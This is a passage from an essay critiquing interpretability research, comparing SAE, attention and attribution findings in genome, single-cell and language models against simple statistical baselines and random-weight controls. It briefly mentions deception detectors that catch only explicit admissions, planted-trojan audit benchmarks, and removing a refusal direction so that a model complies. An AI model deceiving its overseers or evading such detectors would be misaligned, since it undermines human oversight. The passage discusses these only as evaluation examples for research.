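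Two pieces of the post's advice apply directly to fragment length. The first is to avoid validating a finding purely in interpretability terms. By this standard, the correlation between nine SAE features and length is weak evidence, and the fact that a regression on length alone transfers to OPTIMA is much better evidence. The second is that a project claiming to understand a phenomenon needs to make non-trivial predictions and test them, while one recommending a method needs to compare it with simpler methods.

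Goodfire makes both kinds of claim. It tested its Alzheimer's claim on new people. Its triage claim is about a method, and the OPTIMA result doesn't test that claim, because the regression would have scored the same no matter where the idea of using length came from.

A tool can score well on a proxy task but fail at the real one. The post gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss real deception. OPTIMA has a similar weakness if differences in sample handling explain the score on it.

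### Adding to what people already know

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, asked whether an algorithm had found something new or only rediscovered what was already known. They trained a neural network to predict from a mug shot alone whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail a defendant before trial, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625. To learn what the network was using, they generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. People recruited online guessed which face in each pair had the higher prediction and, with feedback, improved from slightly better than chance to nearly 70% correct. Many of them then described the difference as how well groomed the person looked. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated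 with the network's predictions. When the researchers repeated the process with grooming held constant, participants named a heavy or rounded face. Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often.

To measure what the network added, the researchers assembled the facial information that earlier work had linked to such decisions: age, sex, race, skin tone, and ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. On 9,604 cases outside the training data, these variables predicted judges' decisions with an AUROC of 0.586. Adding the network's prediction raised it to 0.633. The two named traits account for only part of that gain, which comes from everything the network detected. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters, both larger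 than the 4.8-point difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

The study also tested the sceptic's baseline by asking other participants to look at pairs of real mug shots, matched on sex, race and age, and guess which defendant the judge had jailed. Each participant saw 50 pairs, with feedback and a reward for accuracy. They did only modestly well, and the network's prediction stayed informative after the researchers accounted for their guesses. These guesses and the known variables together explained just 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who see such cases all the time, hadn't recognised the pattern either.

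Ludwig and Mullainathan had another reason for using outsiders. If they had examined the artificial faces themselves, they might have read almost anything into them. Agreement among outsiders makes that less likely. Goodfire has less of this problem because it measured correlations with length, but its own team still chose which properties to compare the features with.

The mug-shot test is fairly easy to apply to Alzheimer's. Methylation was the known signal, so the test measures how much length adds to it. In OPTIMA, adding length raised the AUROC by 0.29, but the interval for that gain runs from about −0.01 to 0.59 if the two classifiers' errors are independent. Ludwig and Mullainathan could detect a gain as small as 0.047 because they had thousands of cases.

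A statistical gain over known variables also doesn't show that an idea is new. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that it may be impossible to control for every existing hypothesis. In Goodfire's case, the 2020 abstract shows that length was a neglected idea rather than an unknown one. A new idea can still be false. The mug-shot study doesn't establish that grooming causes judges to release people, though an experiment in which volunteers made hypothetical decisions about randomly altered faces offers some support.

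### Understanding for its own sake

All of these standards require a finding to be useful or new. Potts defends a longer view, arguing against people who think analysis is overrated that AI urgently needs scientific theories, much as structural engineers need models of wind shear. Potts also answers the claim that interpretability never improves anything by listing improvements. One is the 2013 work of Zeiler and Fergus, who used their attribution method to find a leading image classifier. The same work supplied the only method that consistently beat the blank map in Casper's test.

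The list is a good answer to anyone who says studying networks is never useful, but it helps less against the sceptic, because Potts counts informal, ad hoc analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. On that definition, plotting a model's errors against sequence length would be interpretability too, and the sceptic would not object to it. Casper also blurs the boundary by treating a circuit diagram and an observation about dataset bias as interchangeable kinds of insight, but does so to judge them against each other.

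Potts also lists fields that people once dismissed, such as number theory before modern encryption. All of these fields eventually proved useful, so the list doesn't show how many others stayed obscure.

However, Potts concedes that interpretability has no real success story in AI safety yet, and urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would put most near-term effort into adversarial testing of its behaviour. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, to prepare for when those tests start to fail.

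*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, gives a sharper defence of understanding. It describes two scoreboards, one for whether we have learned something real about how a model represents or computes things and one for whether a chosen metric improved. The post argues that researchers who try to keep both will end up keeping only the metric, because it is easier to read. They also have to do the extra work of studying internals while competing against black-box methods that don't. The research that survives is then whatever beat the baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from it.

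Whether sceptics are right to object to the extra effort an SAE takes depends on the claim. If an SAE and a plot are both meant to find a pattern in a dataset, the extra effort should count against the SAE. If the claim is about how the network computes its answer, an easier method that predicts the answer equally well isn't really a competitor, because it doesn't explain the computation.

Google DeepMind answers the broader worry by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. It had earlier claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. This predicts that removing the direction will make the model comply, which anyone can check. An explanation that makes no such prediction would be hard to distinguish from one that only sounds plausible.

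When a tool is tested also matters. A commenter on the DeepMind post remarked that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts in the post that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but its members disagree about how much of it to do. According to the post, some researchers at Anthropic find objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Researchers on a project associated with that group spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that they could test. A final check leaves researchers free to follow their curiosity and still catches mistakes, which partly answers the blog post, but funders could still support only the work whose metrics look good.

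If the goal is to understand the model, fragment length could count as a success even if many people had already plotted it, because the finding would be that this particular network relies on length. But that claim still lacks a successful prediction, such as how trimming the fragments in software would change the network's output.

### Why the extremes don't work

Almost no scientific discovery would meet the standard that some sceptics seem to want, which is proof that nobody could have made it any other way. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, yet nobody concludes that Darwin's years of observation were worthless. The finding that judges prefer tidy defendants would also fail this standard, since anyone might have guessed it.

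This standard also has a logical problem when applied to patterns in data. Somebody has to test the data to confirm a pattern, and a sufficiently patient or lucky person could have run the same test first, even for the exclusive-or hidden among half a million pairs. The standard would therefore give interpretability credit only for patterns that nobody can confirm.

Tests that plant a secret in a model, such as Casper's trojan benchmark and the later AuditBench, come closer to meeting this standard, because the investigator's data doesn't have to reveal the secret. But someone might still find the secret by trying enough inputs.

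Some enthusiasts go to the other extreme and accept any true finding as enough, which is too weak a standard. A program that ignores its input and prints "check the length" would meet it. That program would have been correct about SNLI and probably about Pleiades, and it would have taken almost no work to build. Length, word frequency, image brightness and collection date predict something in a great many datasets, so a tool can produce true statements about them without being any good at discovery.

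It is even easier to make a tool look useful if it returns many candidates. If it flags 200 properties and five turn out to matter, its developers can describe those five in detail, but a researcher deciding where to look next also needs to know about the other 195.

### A fair contest

A workable standard between these extremes is that a tool adds value if people using it do better than people using a simpler method, with equal access to the data, comparable effort, and rules that everyone agrees on in advance. The competition comes from Casper, the insistence on trying simple methods from Google DeepMind, and the comparison with existing knowledge from Ludwig and Mullainathan.

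Equal access means that both sides get the same examples, labels and published literature, but only the tool's side can look inside the model. Effort should include the hours of skilled work and the computing needed to train an SAE. Whether it should also include training the model depends on why the model exists. Prima Mente had already built Pleiades to diagnose disease before Goodfire studied it, so that training would not count. If a laboratory trained a large model only to interpret it, all of the training would count. Google DeepMind similarly argues that a complicated tool becomes a reasonable first choice for a team that already has it running.

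The right baseline for a tool also depends on the claim. The tool should be compared with dataset inspection if the claim is about a pattern in the data, and with a black-box method, such as altering the inputs or reading the model's reasoning, if the claim is about what a model does.

Fixing the rules in advance protects both critics and supporters from hindsight. Once everybody knows that the answer is length, plotting length seems obvious, and it is easy to forget the many other plots that would have seemed equally obvious. The details of the baseline can also decide the result, since the medians were uninformative but Goodfire's regional ranks were not. Someone who chooses the baseline afterwards can use the regional ranks to call the discovery trivial, or the medians to call it impossible without the model.

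Ludwig and Mullainathan guarded against one form of this by leaving 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted their article, so months of trying different models couldn't shape the final check. Their main findings held up on those cases.

A contest should also record how much work the tool saved, as well as which side won. Suppose there are ten families of signals in the blood and each takes a year to investigate in the laboratory. If people who inspect the data rank the right family fourth, and people with the tool rank it first, the tool has saved three years. If the people inspecting the data rank it second, the tool has saved only one year, which might not justify an expensive analysis. Each side should have more than one team. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that different people notice different things in the same data, and that even one person notices different things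 on different days, so a single win might be due to who took part or when they looked, and not to the tool.

By this standard, Goodfire's claim about triage is unproven, though not necessarily wrong. Most published discoveries will also be unproven, because researchers rarely organise a contest before they know what they will find. The next best evidence is the result of a simple method that somebody ran on the same data, preferably without knowing the answer. Arguing afterwards that a simple method could have found the same thing is weaker evidence, because hindsight makes the discovery look easier than it was.

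## Genome and single-cell models compared with simple statistics

In biology, databases already record much of what a model might have learned. A researcher can therefore look inside a model for a known evolutionary tree or gene network, then check whether simple counts and averages of the data contain the same information.

### The evolutionary tree in Evo 2

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, was trained on trillions of letters of genetic sequence to predict the next letter. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) reports that the model's activations for bacterial species lie on a curved surface, or manifold, and that distance along this surface correlates with evolutionary distance.

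To test this, Goodfire needed two distances for every pair of species. It calculated the evolutionary distance by adding up the lengths of the branches connecting each pair in the Genome Taxonomy Database's family tree of more than 2,400 bacteria. Those lengths reflect the number of mutations separating the species in 120 standard genes.

To measure the distance between species in Evo 2, Goodfire sampled random stretches of 4,000 letters covering about 5% of each genome and ran them through the model. It averaged one layer's activations over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, using the first 2,000 only as context, and then averaged over all the stretches to get a single point for each species. Goodfire linked each point to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that joined all the species into one network, and measured the angle across each link. The distance between two species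 is the sum of the angles along the shortest route through the network, like the distance between two cities measured along the ground instead of straight through the Earth.

The two distances rose together in a roughly straight line, except at the largest evolutionary distances. Almost all of those involve one order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

Goodfire then looked for a flatter version of the pattern. It trained a projection onto ten directions in the activations, choosing them so that the angles between species matched the evolutionary distances as closely as possible. The correlation was 0.98 on the species used for training and about 0.9 on held-out species, which made up whole branches of the tree and about a fifth of all the species. The second figure is more informative because Goodfire held out whole branches. Species held out at random usually have close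 relatives in the training set, which makes the test easier.

Even at 0.9, this is a rediscovery, because Goodfire supplied the tree and found directions that reproduce it. The result is about Evo 2 and adds nothing to what biologists know about bacteria.

### Whether the control for similar DNA is enough

Related species have similar DNA, and almost any way of encoding DNA will give similar sequences similar codes. Suppose species A, B and C have ten-letter genomes. A and B differ at one position, and both differ from C at five. Nobody would say that plain lists of these letters represent evolution, but counting the mismatches between them places A close to B and far from C, which recovers the tree without a neural network.

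Goodfire anticipated this and therefore drew the stretches independently for each species. Random stretches from two bacterial species will usually contain different genes, so they have no matching positions to compare.

The control answers that version of the objection, but it doesn't remove similarity in the overall composition of genomes. If G and C make up 65% of the letters in one genome and 35% in another, most stretches from the first will be rich in G and C and most from the second will be poor in them, whichever genes they contain. Genomes also differ in how often short combinations such as GATC appear, and related species tend to share these frequencies. Averaging makes the problem worse because it reduces the influence of individual genes while preserving whatever is true of the genome as a whole. At 5% coverage, a genome of four million letters gives about fifty stretches to average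 over.

Goodfire says much of this later in the same post. It compares the frequencies to an author's style and cites earlier work showing that they follow the evolutionary tree. There are 340 possible combinations of one to four letters (4 + 16 + 64 + 256). When Goodfire gave statistics of this kind to a standard machine-learning model, the model predicted the species' positions in the ten-direction projection with a correlation of about 0.9.

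So a table of short-combination counts accounts for most of what the projection contains. This doesn't quite show that the counts would recover the tree as well as Evo 2 does, because predicting positions in the projection is a different task from predicting evolutionary distances. A direct test would train the same kind of projection on the 340 counts for each species and score it on the same held-out branches. A correlation near 0.9 would mean that Evo 2's activations add little information about the tree beyond the counts. A much lower correlation would mean that the model has combined the counts in some useful way or picked up something else. Goodfire reports neither this test nor the same measurement on a copy of Evo 2 with random weights.

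The claim about the model could be true with either result. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 infers which species a DNA sequence comes from and uses that to predict the next letters. This is plausible, since knowing an author's style helps in guessing the next word. But the correlation, like a probe's score, doesn't show that the model uses the relationships between species. Researchers could test that by deleting the ten directions while the model processes DNA and checking whether its predictions get worse.

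*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports the only partial reproduction so far, by two participants in a training programme who had four and a half days and one graphics processor. They found the same general pattern in 2,458 species, but it was much weaker. The correlation for distance along the surface was 0.379, compared with 0.78 for Goodfire, and for the flat projection it was 0.504, compared with 0.98. Goodfire's 0.98 is a training figure, so both flat-projection correlations were measured on species used to fit the projection. The gap between them therefore needs a different explanation from the one the write-up suggests, which is that the figures aren't comparable because Goodfire's came from held-out species.

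The reproducers think the most likely cause is their choice of species, which came from three chunks of a public dataset and may have covered the evolutionary tree unevenly. The sampling within each genome could also have contributed. The write-up mentions five samples per genome. If each sample is a stretch of 4,000 letters, the five together would cover only about 0.5% of a genome of four million letters, which would make the averages much noisier.

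According to the same write-up, one of the datasets used to train Evo 2 includes labels giving each organism's taxonomic classification, inserted about every 131,000 letters. These labels may have given the model some direct help in grouping related species, which makes Goodfire's finding less surprising.

A correlation between distances is also a fairly lenient test. Biologists mostly care about the order in which lineages split, and two trees can have very similar distances but different orders where several splits happened close together. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* tested existing protein models on the harder task of reconstructing trees, and found that they consistently failed despite doing well on standard tests. This result for protein models doesn't transfer directly to Evo 2, but rebuilding the tree from Evo 2's activations and comparing the branching would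 be a better test than comparing distances.

### Attention scores in single-cell models

The comparison missing for Evo 2 exists for two models of gene activity, scGPT and Geneformer. Both were trained on single-cell data, which record how active thousands of genes are in each of millions of cells. Both are transformers, so they contain attention heads, which compute a weight for each pair of inputs that sets how much the model uses one when processing the other. In these models the inputs are genes, and researchers have often read a large weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

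Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested this interpretation with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests, covering both models and four types of cell. Kendiukhov examined separately whether attention weights identify regulatory links that biologists have already recorded, and whether the weights help predict which genes will change when an experimenter alters a particular gene.

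The model's weights do contain real biological information. A preprint of the same work, Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), reports that Geneformer's early layers partly match known contacts between proteins, with an AUROC of 0.64 in the first layer. Late layers match known gene regulation better, with an AUROC of up to 0.75. Grouping cells with similar states before computing the scores improved recovery of known links up to 1.85-fold.

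It is less clear how much of this simply reflects gene expression (how active each gene is). The preprint reports in one place that attention kept 97% of its signal for known regulation after an adjustment for expression, and in another that it lost about 76%. The adjustment method may explain the difference, because a simple linear adjustment accounted for 3% of the variation in the attention scores and a more flexible one for 23%.

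For the second question, Kendiukhov used an experiment that turned down 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 leukaemia cells. For each of these genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with it and checked whether the genes that changed in the experiment came near the top. Ranking by Geneformer's attention gave an AUROC of 0.704, and ranking by the correlation between the two genes' activity, which needs no model, gave 0.703.

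Three even simpler baselines beat both: a gene's average activity, the variance of that activity between cells, and its dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which the experiment fails to detect it. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.88, with variance scoring highest.

These baselines ignore which gene the experimenter altered, so a ranking by variance is the same for all 280 experiments in the attention test. They can still win because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and some are much easier to measure. If a gene averages one detected molecule in every fifty cells, its activity could halve without anyone noticing, whereas a highly active, variable gene will often show a change that passes the statistical threshold. A baseline that always picks highly active, variable genes will therefore be right much of the time.

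This could still leave room for attention to contribute something about the particular pair of genes, so Kendiukhov also tested the combination. The data contained 280 × 1,999 = 559,720 pairs of an altered gene and a possible target, of which 2.8% showed a change:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.704 |
| The three gene statistics | 0.895 |
| The three gene statistics and attention | 0.895 (a change of −0.0004) |

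With so many pairs, the test had a better than 99% chance of detecting an improvement of just 0.005. The published version, unlike the preprint, also tries the procedure on artificial data in which Kendiukhov planted a signal that depended on pairs of genes. The procedure found the signal, so the null result is unlikely to come from an insensitive test.

The results for a second cell type show how much the choice of baseline matters. In retinal cells, over 1,251 experiments, attention had an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.658 for correlation. But variance alone reached 0.866, the three gene statistics together reached 0.942, and adding attention to them improved that by 0.0001. Attention beat correlation because it was a better proxy for the gene statistics, so a researcher who compared it only with correlation could have wrongly concluded that Geneformer had learned regulation that correlation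 misses.

These results don't show that the regulatory links in the attention weights are false. In the preprint, Kendiukhov took the tie between attention and correlation as a sign that training hadn't put any recoverable regulation into the attention patterns. Kendiukhov is more careful in the published version, pointing out that one gene can regulate another and still have little visible effect when altered, because the cell compensates. The task also favours the gene statistics. If it were reversed, so that the target gene was fixed and the task was to identify which of the 280 alterations affects it, variance would be the same for every candidate and would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

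### Removing the supposed regulatory heads

Kendiukhov also tested whether the heads that best match known regulation matter to the prediction. Switching off the 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads that best matched known regulation lowered the AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.701, which is within chance, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but clear drop. Removing the supposed regulatory heads changed the model's outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, so the interventions were strong enough to register. Kendiukhov didn't run this test on scGPT because its design makes single heads hard to switch off.

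This is weaker evidence than the comparison with gene statistics. The AUROC mostly reflects which genes change easily, so a head could carry information about real regulation without affecting the score much. The starting value of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If the altered model was also scored at that layer, removing anything later in the network could not have changed the result. Consistent with this, removing every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly its starting value. The heads that match known regulation are concentrated in late layers, whereas random heads are spread through the whole network and more often feed into layer 13. That alone could explain why removing random heads lowered the score more.

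### A cell-ordering method taken from scGPT

Kendiukhov also reports a much more positive result in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026). Blood cells develop from stem cells through a series of stages into T cells, B cells, monocytes and others. Kendiukhov followed Goodfire's approach to Evo 2 and looked for this hierarchy inside scGPT. An automated AI system tested dozens of candidate patterns against preset thresholds until one passed, and Kendiukhov then turned that pattern into a standalone method.

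The method takes a cell's activity values for 1,200 genes and multiplies them by weight matrices copied from scGPT's attention heads. This result doesn't contradict the evaluation's, because these matrices determine what a head passes on, while the attention weights in the evaluation determine which genes it draws on. The method compares the outputs of the early, middle and late layers, and a small trained adaptor compresses the differences into ten numbers. The adaptor is trained on pairs of cells a known number of developmental steps apart, with essentially the same objective that Goodfire used for its flat projection.

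Kendiukhov compared the result with seven baselines: raw gene activity, the standard data-compression methods PCA and SVD, the neural network scVI, the cell-type classifier CellTypist, and Palantir and DPT, which order cells by development. All were tested on data from people left out of the training set.

| Task | Extracted method | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cells by development (correlation, ignoring direction) | 0.439 | 0.331 (Palantir) |
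| Branch of the blood family, balanced accuracy | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw activity) |
| Branch of the blood family, F1 score | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |
| Developmental stage, balanced accuracy | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw activity) |
| Developmental stage, F1 score | 0.216 | 0.242 (Palantir) |
| Telling CD4 from CD8 T cells, AUROC | 0.867 | 0.849 (scVI) |
| Telling monocytes from macrophages, AUROC | 0.951 | 0.947 (DPT) |

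Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight, and the F1 score also penalises false alarms. The extracted method leads on four of the seven tasks, but only its lead in ordering cells is large, and two of the others are less than half a percentage point.

Part of that lead may come from the adaptor's training, which used the same developmental hierarchy that supplies the correct order in the test. Palantir and DPT order cells by similarity and don't use the hierarchy. But an adaptor trained with the hierarchy can still do badly. Kendiukhov trained another one with the same hierarchy and scGPT matrices, but on averages of similar cells instead of individual cells, and its correlation was 0.235, lower than that of every baseline. The same scGPT weights therefore produced both the best and the worst ordering in the comparison, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the adaptor's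 training.

The method's equations give another reason to doubt how much scGPT contributes. Multiplying by the scGPT matrices and applying the adaptor are both linear operations, so each of the ten final numbers is a weighted sum of the 1,200 gene values, plus a constant. A linear model without scGPT could in principle learn the same sums. scGPT might still contribute by making good sums easier to find from the 6,925 training cells. Training the same adaptor directly on gene activity, with the same developmental steps as labels, and comparing the orderings would test this, but the main benchmark doesn't include that baseline.

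As a rough comparison, Kendiukhov trained a small neural network directly on gene activity to classify cells. The network was better than the extracted method at identifying developmental stages (0.504 against 0.468 in this smaller test) and worse at separating CD4 from CD8 cells (0.827 against 0.856). This suggests that the scGPT matrices help with fine distinctions between cell types, but it doesn't show whether they help with ordering. Kendiukhov also emphasizes that the extracted method beat a larger network trained on scGPT's summaries of the cells, with about a thousandth of the trainable parameters. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the network trained on plain gene activity beat the one trained on the summaries on three of the four measures reported for both.

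The statistical evidence for the lead in ordering is also weaker than it looks. A method that orders cells perfectly but backwards has a correlation of −1, and since the direction is arbitrary, the headline figures ignore the sign. The significance tests apparently keep it, since their average difference between the extracted method and Palantir is 0.293, while the headline figures differ by only 0.108. If so, the tests penalised methods for an arbitrary choice of direction. They also treat 88 splits of the data as separate results even though the splits reuse 15 test donors, a limitation that Kendiukhov acknowledges.

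The pattern held in two outside collections of cells, including one where Kendiukhov changed nothing after training, but failed in a small collection of lung cells. These checks are the developer's own, and Kendiukhov says the work still needs wider replication.

### Present in the model, or adding information

A researcher can show that structure is present in a model by recovering it better than chance. Whether that structure adds information can depend on what it is compared with, so the researcher has to name the comparison. Geneformer's attention added information beyond correlation in retinal cells, but none beyond gene statistics. The evolutionary tree is certainly present in Evo 2, but whether it adds information beyond 340 counts is unknown.

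*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) made several such comparisons using an attribution method. When scGPT and a second family of models identified cell types, the attributions picked out the genes that biologists use as markers far better than ranking genes by activity did. That baseline is rather weak, because a marker is a gene that is more active in one cell type than in others. Ranking genes by that difference would be a much stronger baseline and would also need no model.

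They then trained a model based on scGPT on artificial cells whose regulatory network they had written, so they knew every correct answer. Attributions from the altered gene recovered its direct targets about as well as the model's ordinary predictions, which a black-box method could have used. In a harder, more realistic test, they assumed they knew the regulation of only the six genes that changed most in each experiment. The attributions easily beat randomly chosen targets, but not randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its original number of regulators and targets. The attributions found genes that tend to change, as variance did in Kendiukhov's evaluation, but did not show which gene was responsible.

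The same attributions did better at revealing the state of the model. Early in training, they already matched the known regulation better than those from untrained networks, when the model's predictions did not. In the finished model, the share of attribution on the input naming the altered gene correlated closely with the quality of each prediction (rank correlation 0.897). The correlation was still 0.666 after Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adjusted for the size and spread of the predicted changes, so the attributions carried information about the model's reliability that those properties of its output did not, and that inspecting the training data could not have supplied.

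## Features found in networks with random weights

Goodfire did not repeat its Evo 2 analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, so nobody knows how much of the evolutionary tree would appear without training. Running a tool on an untrained network is a fairly easy way to check, because whatever the tool still finds must come from the data, the network's architecture or the tool itself.

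In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed randomising a model's weights as a control for saliency maps, which overlay attribution scores on an image. Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

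An untrained language model can also have features that look meaningful. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a list of numbers for each token. In an untrained model those numbers are random, but the token "nature" gets the same ones every time it occurs. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "nature", and anyone who reads the inputs that activate it will find "nature" in all of them. The label would be correct, but a keyword search would provide the same information.

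### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with random numbers in place of every weight, drawn to match the mean and variance of the originals
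- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice

The last version was a negative control, because its features should be meaningless.

The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. For each one, a language model read text that strongly activated the feature and wrote a label. A language model then read passages with certain tokens marked and, using only the label, judged whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

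In the largest model, label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance, which shows that the labelling procedure doesn't give high scores to everything. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. On measures of how accurately the SAE rebuilt the activations, the randomised models also tended to be much closer to the trained one than to the noise version.

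It is easy to see why token features exist at the input to a random network, but less obvious why they survive through dozens of random layers. Heap and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose an input is 3.1 times direction a plus 1.4 times direction b. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

W(3.1a + 1.4b) = 3.1(Wa) + 1.4(Wb)

The directions have changed, but the output is still a combination of two directions in the same amounts, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers also include steps that don't preserve such combinations. In small simulations, random networks with these steps seemed to make their inputs even easier to describe with a few directions. The researchers leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

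### Features that respond to a single word

Defenders of SAEs replied that single-token features are the easiest to label. If a feature activates only on "nature", the label "the word 'nature'" predicts almost perfectly when it activates. A feature for sarcasm or broken promises would be far more interesting, but its label would probably score lower because it is less clear what counts as an example.

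Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. The team used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that activates on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, whereas in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Training had therefore changed the features in a way the average label score did not reflect. But entropy can't replace that score, because the meaningless features of the noise version also had high entropy.

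Anthropic researchers had run a similar control in 2023 and described it in Transformer Circuits Thread. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of a one-layer language model, which kept the same weights but destroyed their arrangement. An SAE trained on the shuffled model found many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other features activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers couldn't find sensible labels for them.

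The unshuffled model had features for DNA sequences, Arabic script and base64, which writes computer data as letters and digits. One of its three base64 features responded to strings that decode into readable text. Anthropic concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. That seems right, though the conclusion depends on the researchers' own attempts to label the shuffled model's features. They used a blinded rater to compare features with single neurons, but reported no blind ratings comparing the shuffled and unshuffled models.

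Trained models have single-token features too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that 91% of those in GPT-2 Small were in the first layer, layer 0, which fits the idea that later layers build something more abstract. It also found that removing such a feature could wipe out the model's handling of its token when the feature came from one family of SAEs, but that other features almost immediately compensated when it came from another family. So whether a model seems to need a particular feature can depend on which SAE the researcher chose.

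An average over all features is the wrong measure for answering the sceptic's question. A better score would measure how much a feature's label adds to the best rule based on a single word. The "nature" feature would then score zero in any network, and a network with random weights would have far fewer ways to score well.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the SAE itself in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and built each activation by adding together about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

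In the more realistic version, the most common true features occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs' reconstructions captured around 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

These figures can both be true because, with frequencies spread this way, the most common 9% of true features account for about 59% of all feature activations. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features. It would miss the rare ones, such as a signal of deception, that a researcher might be looking for.

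The researchers also tried a version in which every true feature was equally common, so frequency could not explain the result. The same three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features; BatchTopK, for example, closely matched 3 of the 3,200 directions. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the data fairly well. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

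### Random directions in a trained model

For their second test, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations, mostly from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. An SAE has two parts. The encoder decides which features are active and how strongly, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. The researchers built three baselines by interfering with one part or the other:

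- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can move only a limited distance.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to, while the directions and activation thresholds are learned.

In these baselines, Gemma keeps its trained weights, so its activations still contain whatever it has learned, and the unfrozen part of the SAE can adapt to them. Freezing part of the SAE therefore tests whether a score depends on the SAE finding the right dictionary, whereas randomising the network tests whether the score depends on what the model learned.

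In the study's summary, fully trained SAEs score 0.90 for interpretability against 0.87 for the baselines, 0.72 against 0.69 for probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing. The interpretability score again comes from a test of automatic labels. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment or programming language. Editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

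The summary's probing and editing figures come from different baselines, as the full results for BatchTopK show:

| Score | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, best five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

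No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but is far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder nearly matches it on editing but is far behind on probing. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-feature probing and editing. Three training runs per SAE are too few to show that the scores are equal in the other 19. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match the trained SAE overall, but many of the gaps are small. If the scores measured whether an SAE had found the right directions, the gaps should be large.

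The editing score is also misleading because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, and such an edit fails the first test but passes the second. One broken baseline on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance, and probes on it performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. On that model and on a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing, so only the middle layer of Gemma provides a useful comparison.

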